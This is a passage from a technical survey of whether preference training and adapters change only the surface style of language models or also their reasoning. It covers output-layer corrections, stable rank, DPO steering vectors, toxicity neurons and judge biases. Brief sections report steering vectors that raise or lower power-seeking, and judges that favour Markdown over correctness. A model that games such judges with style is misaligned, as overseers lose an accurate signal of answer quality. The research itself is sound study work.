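The output-layer adjustment mentioned earlier was Chen and colleagues' way of measuring how much of alignment is superficial. The last step in a language model multiplies the final hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$ to give every token in the vocabulary a score. Chen and colleagues froze everything before this step and trained a correction $\Delta W$ to the matrix:

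$$\text{token scores} = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

They trained the correction by distillation. They gave the base model and the chat model the same text and adjusted $\Delta W$ to bring the two models' next-token probabilities as close as possible, as measured by the KL divergence summed over all tokens. Distillation passes on only what the chat model already does, whereas training on newly written answers might have added information that the chat model lacked.

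The table gives results for each base model, the base model with the correction, and its aligned version. The GSM8K column shows accuracy. The TruthfulQA column shows the share of answers that two judge models rated both true and informative. The last column shows a toxicity score, where lower is better.

| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.037 / 0.140 / 0.230 | 0.34 / 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
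| Llama-2-13B | 0.066 / 0.226 / 0.324 | 0.23 / 0.55 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.224 / 0.277 / 0.440 | 0.33 / 0.64 / 0.75 | 0.86 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.638 / 0.670 / 0.723 | 0.40 / 0.65 / 0.74 | 0.81 / 0.00 / 0.00 |

The correction removed all measured toxicity but achieved only part of the gain in mathematics: 53% for Llama-2-7B, 62% for Llama-2-13B, 38% for Qwen and 25% for Mistral. On TruthfulQA it achieved between 67% and 94% of the gain. That test had only 100 questions, so the two-point gap for Llama-2-7B could easily be chance. The mathematics test had 1,319 questions, enough to make the remaining gap clear for the Llama models.

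Two features of the set-up make the correction look better than it is. Chen and colleagues trained the correction on different questions from the same four benchmarks they tested it on, whereas URIAL's prompt is general. Also, a toxicity score of zero doesn't show that the model still helps with harmless requests, since a refusal isn't toxic.

#### Early and late tokens

The correction worked best at the start of an answer. Over 100 test samples, the base and chat models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens, and the correction brought that difference close to zero, but some difference remained later in the answer. A likely reason is that the opening of a good answer depends little on the question. "To find the total cost" could begin the answers to thousands of maths problems, so a single adjustment to the output layer can learn it, but the right number in the fourth line depends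 on everything before it.

A better opening can still improve the result, because each word the model generates depends on the words before it. In one of Chen and colleagues' problems, an alarm rings four times, then three times as long, then half as long as the second time. The base model added 4, 3 and 2. With the correction, it began by breaking the problem into steps, worked out 4, 12 and 6, and reached 22. The frozen layers could evidently do this arithmetic once the text had laid out the steps.

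They couldn't always do so. In another problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The corrected model again set out its steps clearly, but it counted only three sprints for the whole week and answered 180 metres. The chat model gave the correct answer, 540 metres.

Chen and colleagues also built a version that adjusts the base model's highest token scores instead of using its hidden states. They fitted this version to the 7B models and then applied it to Llama-2-13B. The larger model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 0.066 to 0.168, and its toxicity score fell from 0.85 to zero. Much of what the output layer learned therefore carried over to a model it had not been trained with. This fits the idea of a common assistant manner, but it also shows that a simple, portable adjustment can change behavior.

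#### How this differs from a low-rank adapter

The output-layer correction $\Delta W$ contains about 131 million numbers, because Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. That is more than 40 times as many as in the previous section's rank-1 adapter, which covers every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B. But the correction acts only after the earlier layers have processed the text, so it can change how tokens are ranked for a given hidden state but can't add information that those layers left out.

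An adapter has far fewer parameters than a correction to the output layer, but it can act at every layer. In the sprint problem, an adapter on the attention matrices could help the model use the words "three times a week" while it computes the total. This difference in position may be why Morris and colleagues could improve mathematical reasoning with 13 trained parameters while a correction of 131 million fell short, although the two experiments also used different models and objectives. A small adapter may therefore be able to produce results that a correction to the output layer can't. Even where such a correction is enough, as with removing toxicity, an adapter trained for the same purpose may change more than the choice of words.

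### What more training data improves

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the prediction that a few examples are enough. They used SFT, apparently on all the weights, to train Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of a single task such as mathematics, coding or multi-step questions. Within that range, accuracy kept rising roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in data multiplied accuracy by about the same factor.

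The study also used GPT-4o to sort Llama-3-8B's wrong answers by type. The training answers followed a fixed format of smaller questions leading to a final answer. The model had largely learned this format after 100 examples and improved little at it with further training, but its reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. This supports one part of the superficial alignment hypothesis, that style takes very few examples to learn, but is evidence against the idea that there is only style to learn.

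Their comparison of two small datasets is directly relevant to preference labels. They trained one Llama-3-8B model on LIMA's 1,000 conversations and another on 1,000 examples of the task itself, then had GPT-4o choose between the two models' answers.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge chose LIMA model | Judge chose task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
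| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

The judge chose the LIMA model's answer on 84.4% of the maths problems, although the task model was more accurate. The task model's accuracy was 31.8 percentage points higher, so it was right and the LIMA model wrong on at least 31.8% of the problems. The judge didn't choose the LIMA model on the other 15.6%, so it must have chosen a wrong answer over a right one on at least 16% of all the problems. A preference dataset built from this judge's choices would teach a model to write like an assistant but make it worse at arithmetic.

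The result also weakens the earlier evidence for the hypothesis, since Zhou and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both relied on overall impressions or on ratings by judges. A judge that rewards an assistant's manner will rate a model much higher after a little training in manner. But judges don't always make this mistake, and GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model on the multi-step questions.

Raghavendra and colleagues also examined whether tuning can add knowledge. They trained two versions of Llama-3-8B on 100 news events from after its pretraining data ended. One was the base model, and the other had already been tuned to answer multi-step questions about older facts. On new questions that combined an event with another fact, the base model scored 37% and the version with earlier tuning scored 55%. The earlier tuning improved the model's ability to use facts it learned later, which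 is hard to describe as a change of format.

### The shortest program that adapts a model

Slow improvement with more data is compatible with a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which most of the gain comes cheaply and the last part is expensive. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make this form precise. They ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task when it can use the pretrained model for free:

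$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{length of } P : \text{score of } P \text{ on } T \ge \delta \,\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the score to reach and $\theta$ the model's weights. The program $P$ includes any prompt, training examples or adapter weights it needs, and its length is measured in bits. The hypothesis is that, with access to the model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise require a very long one. No fixed length separates short programs from long ones, so the researchers report a curve of lengths and scores instead of a single verdict.

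No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones in three ways. The first kind of program contains a prompt. The second contains a few training examples, compressed using the model itself, and fine-tunes the model on them before using it. The third contains the weights of a trained LoRA adapter, usually stored at 16 bits per number. Prompts mostly gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths and adapters at the longest.

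On GSM8K, the three base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The program's length overstates how much information about mathematics it contains. The Python script for the prompting methods takes up 3,704 bits, so if the program used a prompt, as most of the shortest ones did, the compressed prompt accounts for only about 650 bits. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised the score only to 78.4%.

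Vergara-Browne and colleagues use these curves to answer Raghavendra and colleagues. Accuracy that keeps rising with more data doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a high score can require little information no matter how much more the last few points require.

They also criticise the output-layer test. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were longer and scored lower than the best programs of other kinds. The correction for Llama-2-7B would take about 2.1 billion bits at 16 bits per number, which makes it a strange standard for a small change. They also see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only when a single linear layer can extract it from the hidden states.

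The criticism is fair if "superficial" means that adaptation requires little information. Chen and colleagues instead asked whether a change can happen without altering how the model processes text. The same gain in mathematics can require little information and still alter that processing.

Program length also has limits as a measure. Every measured length is an upper bound, since a shorter program may exist. Length doesn't distinguish style from conduct, because "number your points" and "refuse every request" are about equally long. The result also depends on how the task is scored. If labellers who favour tidy layout did the scoring, an instruction to number the points in every answer could score well without making the answers any better.

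### Separating the effect of preference data

Neither measure isolates what a model learns from preference pairs. The chat versions of Llama-2 went through SFT before RLHF, and Chen and colleagues' correction imitates the combined result of both. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained on example answers with no rejected alternatives, and scored the results automatically, for example by checking whether a sum was correct.

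Both methods could start from an SFT model instead. Researchers could freeze that model, train a correction to its output layer to imitate the same model after DPO, and see which of DPO's effects the correction reproduces. Repeating this for two models tuned on the same preference pairs, one with an adapter and one in full, would show whether the adapter's changes are easier to imitate at the output layer.

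Laubrock comes closer to separating the effects of the training stages by testing published checkpoints from each one. The models had to judge whether a German text was written by a person or by an AI. The score, $d'$, is zero when a model can't tell the two apart, positive when it tends to label them correctly and negative when it tends to swap them. On textbook summaries, OLMo 2 scored −0.12 as a base model, −0.50 after SFT, −0.46 after preference training and −0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Nearly all the change came from SFT, and most of the other comparisons showed a similar pattern. An exception was OLMo 3 Instruct on short chat messages, which scored −0.09 after SFT and −0.30 after DPO.

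This suggests that studies of finished chat models may credit preference training with changes that SFT had already made. But preference pairs may have little to do with recognising AI-written text, in which case DPO would have little effect on that judgement. Where the pairs do carry a signal about conduct, preference training can matter more, as it did for harmful requests in the experiments by Bhalla and colleagues.

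## What changes inside the model

Another argument for the surface hypothesis is based on the trained weights and hidden states instead of the model's answers. The first step is that an adapter trained on preference pairs changes the model in very few directions. The second is that such a change can only steer the model, pushing every answer the same way. The third is that steering is superficial because it leaves the model's knowledge and reasoning unchanged. Any of these steps could be wrong even if the one before it is right.

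### Counting directions with stable rank

An adapter's nominal rank only sets an upper limit. A rank-128 adapter can change a layer's output in 128 directions, but nearly all of its effect may lie in one or two of them. Researchers measure this with the stable rank of the weight change $\Delta W$:

$$\text{srank}(\Delta W) = \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

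The stable rank of a matrix is its squared Frobenius norm (the sum of its squared entries) divided by the square of its largest singular value. The singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the strengths of the matrix's separate directions, in descending order. A matrix with singular values 10, 3 and 1 has a stable rank of (100 + 9 + 1)/100 = 1.1, although its ordinary rank is 3. If the three singular values were equal, the stable rank would also be 3.

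*Low Stable-Rank Structure in LoRA-DPO Adapters on Pythia 70M–1B* (Basu, 2026) measured the stable rank of adapters trained with DPO on four sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models. The adapters had a nominal rank of 128 and were trained on 2,000 examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between assistant replies. Their stable rank averaged about 3.6 and hardly changed across model sizes from 70 million to 1 billion parameters.

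A stable rank of 3.6 doesn't establish Basu's conclusion that the adapters effectively use three or four directions. Stable rank is one divided by the strongest direction's share of the total squared size, so 3.6 means the strongest direction has a share of 28%. The remaining 72% could lie in three more directions or be spread over 127 directions with about 0.6% each. If each weak direction corrected a different fact, the stable rank would hardly reflect them.

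Low stable ranks also occur without preference training. Basu found similar values in adapters trained on the chosen answers alone, as in ordinary language modelling. In *PoLAR*, Lion, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used supervised training on commonsense reasoning tasks to tune Llama-2-7B with rank-32 adapters. They found stable ranks as low as 1.06, which means that one direction has 94% of the squared size. These tasks require correct answers, so a low stable rank doesn't show that an adapter has learned only tone or layout.

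The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects the count. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) compares single training steps of rank-128 adapters on GPT-2 Small. Steps made with AdamW, a standard optimiser, had a low stable rank, while steps made with Muon, a newer one, spread over more directions. Training time may matter too. Basu's runs ended after 800 steps with the loss still falling, and Basu saved no intermediate adapters, so nobody knows whether the figure of 3.6 would have held with longer training.

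Updates with similar stable ranks can also use different directions. In the 1-billion-parameter model, Basu compared the five strongest directions from DPO with the five strongest from language modelling, and found that they overlapped three to five times as much as expected by chance. But the overlap expected by chance is only about 0.24% for hidden states of 2,048 numbers, so the measured overlap was still around 1%, and the two kinds of training mostly used different directions.

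*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning of Tulu-3 8B with DPO produced weight updates with an average rank above 99% of the maximum. This is compatible with the adapter results, because ordinary rank counts every direction, however weak. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 4,095 of 0.01 has a rank of 4,096 but a stable rank of 1.004. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DPO left most weights unchanged when the answers in the preference data resembled the model's own. When they didn't, DPO on zephyr-7b-beta changed about 93% of the weights.

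Stable rank, like the intruder dimensions discussed earlier, describes the shape of a weight change, not how the tuned model behaves. Basu found almost no correlation between stable rank and the reward margin, which is how far the implicit reward of a chosen answer exceeds that of the rejected one on new pairs. But the comparison covered only five trained models, so it could easily have missed a real link. Other features of the weights may be more closely related to behavior. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.72, across 24 adapters, between a score computed from the weights and the rate at which models complied with harmful requests.

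### A single direction can still depend on the prompt

As explained earlier, the size of an adapter's effect depends on the input. This is true even of an adapter that uses only one direction, with one column $b$ and one row $a$. Its effect on a hidden state $h$ is

$$\Delta W h = b\,(a \cdot h)$$

Suppose $b$ makes the model more likely to refuse, and $a \cdot h$ measures how dangerous a request is. It might be 4 for a request to help with a burglary and 0.1 for a request for a cake recipe. The adapter would then push the model towards refusal 40 times as hard for the burglary request, whereas a constant shift would push equally hard for both.

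The amount $a \cdot h$ can also change sign. In Feng and Yang's question-matching task, a model could express everything it learned by moving its final hidden state along a single direction, one way for questions that match and the other way for questions that don't. Its accuracy would then depend entirely on choosing the correct sign for each pair of questions.

A large model also has adapters on hundreds of matrices. The output of one feeds into the next, with nonlinear steps in between, so even rank-1 adapters can have a combined effect in many directions. This may partly explain why rank-1 adapters kept up with full fine-tuning in Thinking Machines Lab's reinforcement learning experiments.

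In one experiment, Basu used DPO to train only the bias terms, which don't respond to the prompt. After 800 steps, the loss had fallen from 0.693 to 0.660 with bias training and to 0.487 with LoRA. Bias training therefore reduced the loss by 0.033, about 16% of LoRA's reduction of 0.206. (Basu's page gives 16% as the size of the gap between the two methods, but the gap is 84%.) This suggests that most of what the LoRA adapter learned depended on the input. The result is tentative, because bias terms may need a much higher learning rate than an adapter, and Basu's page describes no search for the best rate.

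### The case for a shared steering vector

Raina and colleagues make the most detailed case that DPO only steers the model. For *D-STEER*, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on HH-RLHF and on OASST1, an open collection of assistant conversations. They don't state whether they trained an adapter or all the weights. For each new prompt, they subtracted the final layer's hidden state before DPO from its hidden state after DPO. They then compared each of these shifts with the average shift.

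The shifts were nearly parallel. Their cosine similarity to the average shift, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones, was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. In a matrix of all the shifts, the second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first.

This is fair evidence that DPO added a large shared shift to the hidden states. But the same figures could arise if DPO had also made a separate correction for every prompt. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts gets a shared shift of length 3 and a correction of length 1, perpendicular to the shared shift and to every other correction. The cosine similarity between each prompt's total shift and the average is then 0.95, and the second singular value is about 1% of the first. Both numbers fit the reported results, even though the model has learned a separate correction for each prompt.

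Cosine similarity also ignores length. In the burglary and cake example, the two shifts have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, even though one is 40 times as long as the other. Raina and colleagues write the shift as $\alpha(x)\,v^*$, where $v^*$ is the average direction and the amount $\alpha(x)$ varies with the prompt. Determining $\alpha(x)$ could involve a great deal of judgement.

The hidden states appear to come from the end of the prompt, just before the answer begins, which probably also favours a shared shift. In the output-layer experiments described earlier, tuned and base models differed most in the first few tokens of an answer, where the wording depends least on the question. Raina and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained by SFT on the chosen answers, so the shared shift could be a general effect of fine-tuning.

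#### The derivation

*D-STEER* also offers a mathematical argument. If the two answers in a pair are single tokens that follow the same text, the difference in their log-probabilities is

$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = h(x) \cdot (e_w - e_l)$$

DPO lowers its loss by moving the final hidden state $h(x)$ towards $e_w$ and away from $e_l$, the output embeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens. The output layer scores each token by multiplying its embedding with $h(x)$. Raina and colleagues infer that DPO learns a single steering vector and doesn't reorganise what the model represents.

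This argument has the same two gaps as the one in *MetaSteer*. The equation holds only where two answers first differ. After that, each answer has its own hidden states, almost 400 for two answers of 200 tokens. The embedding difference also changes from pair to pair. One pair might contrast "dense" with "cold", and another might contrast the numeral that opens a list with the first word of a paragraph. *D-STEER* uses the same symbol for these embedding differences and for the measured average shift, but the derivation doesn't show that they are equal.

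Any training on next tokens produces a gradient of the same kind. In pretraining and SFT, the loss for a target token $y$ moves the final hidden state in the direction

$$e_y - \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\, e_z$$

Pretraining pushes the model's final hidden state towards the correct token's embedding and away from the average embedding of the tokens the model expects. Suppose a model is completing "Ice floats because it is less" and gives "dense" and "cold" a probability of 50% each. If the correct token is "dense", the push is $\tfrac{1}{2}(e_{\text{dense}} - e_{\text{cold}})$. DPO with "dense" as the chosen token and "cold" as the rejected one pushes in the same direction. The form of this gradient therefore doesn't prove that DPO can't teach beliefs, because the model learned its physics from pretraining, whose gradient has the same form.

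The gradient at the final hidden state describes only how that vector should change. Training produces the change by adjusting weights, often in much earlier layers. To make "dense" more likely, training could raise that word's score in every context, or it could make the model use information it has learned about ice and water. The two changes would look identical in the model's output for this sentence.

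#### Reversing the shift

Raina and colleagues next subtracted the average shift from the DPO model's hidden states. As they subtracted more of it, safety and preference scores fell, and once they removed the full shift, the model behaved almost like the original. They take this as evidence that the alignment was only a thin layer over an unchanged model.

However, the result adds little evidence beyond the cosine similarities. With the output layer frozen, the final hidden state determines the probability of every next token. If most of the change in that state lies along one vector, removing the vector must restore most of the original behaviour, regardless of how the model produced the change. Even if a model had learned to tell matching questions from non-matching ones, a suitable correction to its final hidden state would hide that skill without removing it from the earlier layers.

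### What a true constant shift can do

The last step of the argument, from steering to superficiality, is easier to test with steering vectors, which really are constant. Cao and colleagues trained a vector on preference pairs and, by changing its size and sign, could make a model more or less inclined to seek power, for example. Seeking power counts as conduct under the rewriting test, so a constant shift can change more than style. The vector is constant only where it enters the model, because later layers combine it with the rest of the hidden state.

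Cao and colleagues trained the vector on preference pairs instead of averaging differences between hidden states, and they give an example in which the averaging method failed. That method appends an answer that shows a behaviour to one copy of a multiple-choice question and the opposite answer to another copy, subtracts the hidden states, and averages the differences across questions. The example question was whether to keep a find of buried gold secret or report it to the authorities. The researchers gave Llama-2-7b-chat the answer that it should keep the gold and added the averaged vector for seeking wealth, but the model's continuation advised against keeping the gold.

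The averaged vector reflected a real difference in how the model represented the two answers, but that difference didn't control what the model wrote next.

### Whether information is present, used or new

Studies of hidden states can support three different claims. For the ice question, a probe can establish that someone can read the right explanation from the model's hidden states. To show that the model uses this information when it writes its answer, researchers must change the hidden states and check whether the answer changes. To show that preference training put the information there, they must compare the same model before and after training.

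In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained probes to tell chosen answers from rejected ones in three preference datasets. They did this for pretrained models and for the same models after SFT and preference training. The latter appear to be the developers' released chat models, not models tuned with adapters. Each cell gives the probe's accuracy in percent before and after SFT and preference training.

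| Dataset | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58.2 / 57.7 | 61.5 / 61.0 | 57.7 / 59.4 |
| Nectar | 77.7 / 79.4 | 79.0 / 80.4 | 75.3 / 76.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 62.6 / 62.8 | 60.2 / 62.3 | 62.1 / 60.0 |

Training changed probe accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points, with an average gain of 0.6. Each accuracy figure has an uncertainty of 1.5 to 4 points, so training had no clear effect on how well a probe could read the preferences. Accuracy on HH-RLHF also had little room to improve, because human annotators agree on only about 63% of its pairs.

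Most of what the probes detect was therefore already present after pretraining. This fits the view that preference training draws on what a model already represents. It doesn't show whether the probes detect correctness, tone or length. On Nectar, Galatolo and Beloucif found that the probe's errors tended to occur when the chosen and rejected answers differed in length, which suggests that length affected its predictions. Training the probe on pairs with equal length and layout could show what else it detects.

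Even if probe accuracy stays the same, the model may also use the information very differently. In Laubrock's experiments, described earlier, some base models represented whether a statement was true but didn't use this in their answers until after post-training. Galatolo and Beloucif found a similar gap in a tuned model. When they asked the instruction-tuned Qwen 3 0.6B which of two answers was better, it did no better than chance on any of the three datasets, even though the probe was 58% to 76% accurate on the same model family. Larger models did much better on Nectar and UltraFeedback, with Qwen 3 14B reaching 90% and 71%.

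The researchers also measured the distance between the average hidden state for chosen answers and the average for rejected ones. After SFT and preference training, this distance was up to 40% greater on the standard datasets. A greater distance doesn't necessarily make the answers easier to tell apart. If training multiplied every hidden state by 1.4, the distance would rise by 40%, but so would the spread around each average, and a probe would be no more accurate.

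On PRISM, a dataset of choices by people from many countries, the pretrained model's average hidden states differed between chosen and rejected answers. After tuning, the difference was much smaller or absent. Preference training may therefore make some people's preferences harder to detect in the hidden states, while leaving the usual benchmark preferences about as easy to detect as before.

### Moving hidden states between models

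Activation patching tests whether a model uses information in its hidden states. A researcher runs the tuned and base models on the same text, copies the tuned model's hidden states at one layer into the base model, and lets the base model finish its computation. If the base model now favours the chosen answer more strongly, the copied states contain information that its later layers can use to favour that answer.

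In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) applied patching to Llama-3.2-1B and its Instruct version, using 80 pairs from Anthropic's preference data. Patching had the largest effect at layer 8 of 16 and little effect in early and late layers. Chaudhury concludes that alignment is located in a narrow part of the model.

The experiment doesn't support such a precise location. A hidden state at layer 8 contains the results of all the earlier layers, so a peak there doesn't mean that training mainly changed layer 8. The two models also differ by all of Meta's post-training, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of preference pairs, and neither model involves a separate adapter. A regression meant to confirm the importance of layer 8 gave only that layer a nonzero coefficient, but it was negative (−0.18), meaning that patching tended to help less where the two models' layer 8 states differed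 more.

Chaudhury also patched in a version of the tuned states at layer 9 that kept only their four strongest components. The effect was as large as with the full states (161.6 against 160.3 in log-probability). This could mean that alignment uses very few directions, but the patch may instead have worked through something generic, because four components can carry little of a particular text's content. For example, a disturbance that makes all text less likely would lower the log-probability of the longer answer in each pair more.

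### How DPO reduces toxicity

A study of toxic language shows more clearly what DPO changes. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to four models using 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. They then gave the models 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit extremely toxic text and scored the outputs with a classifier.

Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds its own vector to the hidden state, multiplied by an activation that depends on the text. Lee and colleagues argued in 2024 that DPO works mainly by lowering the activations of a few neurons whose vectors point towards toxic words. To test this, Yang and colleagues set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons in the original models to their average values after DPO, without fixing the activations of the other neurons.

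The table gives toxicity scores, where lower is better. The fixed shift subtracts a single vector, taken from a toxicity probe, from the final layer's hidden states. The last column uses the same kind of patching as the column before it, but on all the neurons that contributed less toxicity after DPO than before.

| Model | Original | After DPO | Fixed shift | 256 toxic neurons | All neurons that helped |
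|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.310 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.335 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.350 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect. An earlier workshop abstract, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, apparently from the same project, put their share at 31.8%. The later study covers four models and gives the better estimate, but both results contradict the idea that DPO mainly switches off a few toxic neurons.

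DPO made small changes almost everywhere. The neurons' vectors barely moved, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the originals, but their activations shifted throughout the network. Between 52% and 58% of neurons came to contribute less toxicity, and most of the rest came to contribute more. These changes partly cancelled out, leaving an overall reduction in toxicity. Some of the neurons that helped reduce it have vectors that point away from toxic words, and DPO made these neurons more active.

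The last column shows that the helpful changes together are enough to explain the effect. They produce 85% of DPO's reduction in Llama, 94% in Gemma, and more than all of it in the other two models. They can exceed DPO because this test leaves out the neurons that changed in the wrong direction.

A change can therefore involve nearly every neuron and still have a simple result. Subtracting a fixed vector at the final layer achieved between 50% and 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. This subtraction does little more than raise or lower each word's score by a set amount, so a constant penalty on toxic words could explain nearly all of the measured improvement in Gemma but only half in Mistral.

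Making text less toxic can change its style or its content. Deleting a swear word from a piece of advice leaves the advice intact, but deleting a threat changes what the text says. The classifier counts both swear words and threats as toxicity, so its scores can show that DPO made the text less offensive, but not whether the models expressed the same claims more politely.

### Where adapters have their effect

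If preference training made only small adjustments to the output, adapters in the last layers should be enough. In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025) tested where adapters work best, using DPO on 10,000 HH-RLHF pairs. They put rank-16 adapters on the attention matrices in blocks of neighbouring layers and trained each arrangement three times.

Adapters on a block of layers near the middle of the model gave the lowest loss on new preference pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the loss was 0.6919 with adapters on the first nine layers and 0.6753 with the best block, layers 13 to 21 (counting from zero). In Llama-3.1-8B, the best block was layers 6 to 16, with a loss of 0.6559. All three losses are close to the starting value of 0.693, so the adapters had learned only a modest amount about the preferences.

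To test whether depth mattered, the researchers spread the same number of trained parameters over all layers. Training adapters in only the middle third of layers still gave a lower loss, by 0.0086 in Qwen and 0.0057 in Llama. The lower loss didn't reliably lead to better answers. In Qwen, one AI judge preferred the model with middle adapters and another found no clear difference. In Llama, both judges preferred the model with adapters spread over all layers.

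Chen, Dong and Zhang also trained adapters on every layer and then switched some of them off. The table shows the share of the loss reduction that remained when they kept the adapters on only one third of the layers.

| Adapters kept | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 15.7% | 49.7% |
| Middle third | 76.5% | 64.5% |
| Last third | 29.1% | 12.7% |

The shares in each column add up to more than 100%, so the effects of the thirds partly overlap. Even so, the last third had little effect by itself. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Raina and colleagues that DPO's effect is typically restricted to the last few layers. Both findings can hold if they concern different things. Raina and colleagues looked at hidden states, and a change made in the middle of a network carries into every later layer and can grow along the way. The last layers may therefore show the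 largest shift even though adapters in earlier layers caused it.

Changes in loss again did not match changes in answer quality. Switching off the middle third raised the loss in both models but had no clear effect on an AI judge's ratings of the answers. In Llama, switching off the first third lowered the average rating most, by 0.46 points on a five-point scale. An adapter's position also doesn't establish what it learned, since a model's middle layers could determine whether an answer uses a numbered list or whether it includes an explanation.

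The method of Chen, Dong and Zhang could be combined with probes to find out what an adapter adds. A team could train an adapter on pairs like those about ice, with the same layout in both answers. With the adapter off and then on, the team could test whether a probe can tell right explanations from wrong ones, and whether removing the direction the probe relies on makes the model's own explanations worse. If the probe works in both cases but the removal makes explanations worse only with the adapter on, training has taught the model to use physics it already represented. If the probe works only with the adapter on, training has either added that information or made it much easier to read.

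## Whether the change holds beyond the training examples

Suppose a model with an adapter trained on the ice pairs now gives correct, neatly numbered answers about ice. The adapter may have learned physics that also helps with questions about steam, or only a way of laying out answers. New questions can separate these possibilities only if the scoring distinguishes correct physics from neat layout. Many teams score answers with a judge, a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one, or with a leaderboard that ranks models by thousands of such choices. If the judge favours numbered lists, a model that has learned only to number its points will win as easily on new questions as on familiar ones.

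### How strongly judges favour style

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. Another set paired an answer with a padded version almost three times as long. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. Each score in the table is the share of verdicts for the Markdown or longer answer minus the share for the other answer, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose the Markdown or longer answer.

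| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

If Gemini 2.5 Pro never called a tie, a score of 0.76 means it picked the Markdown version 88% of the time. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs picked it only 57% of the time on average. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of the judges favoured Markdown more than its readability justifies.

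Length had no consistent effect across judges. All five picked a complete answer over a cut-off one in at least 88% of cases, so they respond to content when the difference is large. The judges are least reliable when an adapter has changed the layout a lot and the content a little, which is the case in dispute here.

Better instructions help judges somewhat. Soumik had judges score each answer against a list of criteria, reason step by step and repeat the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human labels by 11.5 percentage points, to 69.5%. But agreement with human labels is a poor test for style bias, because the labellers can favour tidy layout too.

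Newer judges lack some of the biases of older ones. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested seven language models as judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. Swapping the order of the answers hardly affected the 2026 language models but changed verdicts in all eight typed decision models.

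A judge may also change its verdict when given the same prompt twice. Lukassen and colleagues therefore sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the changes due to repetition alone. For example, if a new tone changes 12% of a judge's verdicts and repetition changes 4%, the tone accounts for 8 percentage points.

Emotional tone affected the typed decision models most. When the better answer was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Both answers in these pairs were meant to reach the correct result, and the better one was clearer. An angry tone might make an explanation less clear, so some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable. Still, a judge this sensitive to tone is a poor guide to which of two tuned models explains things better.

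As judges, the 2026 language models were less biased overall than typed decision models, although the same prompts tended to mislead both. Typed decision models cost about 1/37 as much, so a team with many adapters to compare has a strong reason to use them.

### Subtracting style from a score

A leaderboard can correct for style after collecting the votes. One way is to add a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

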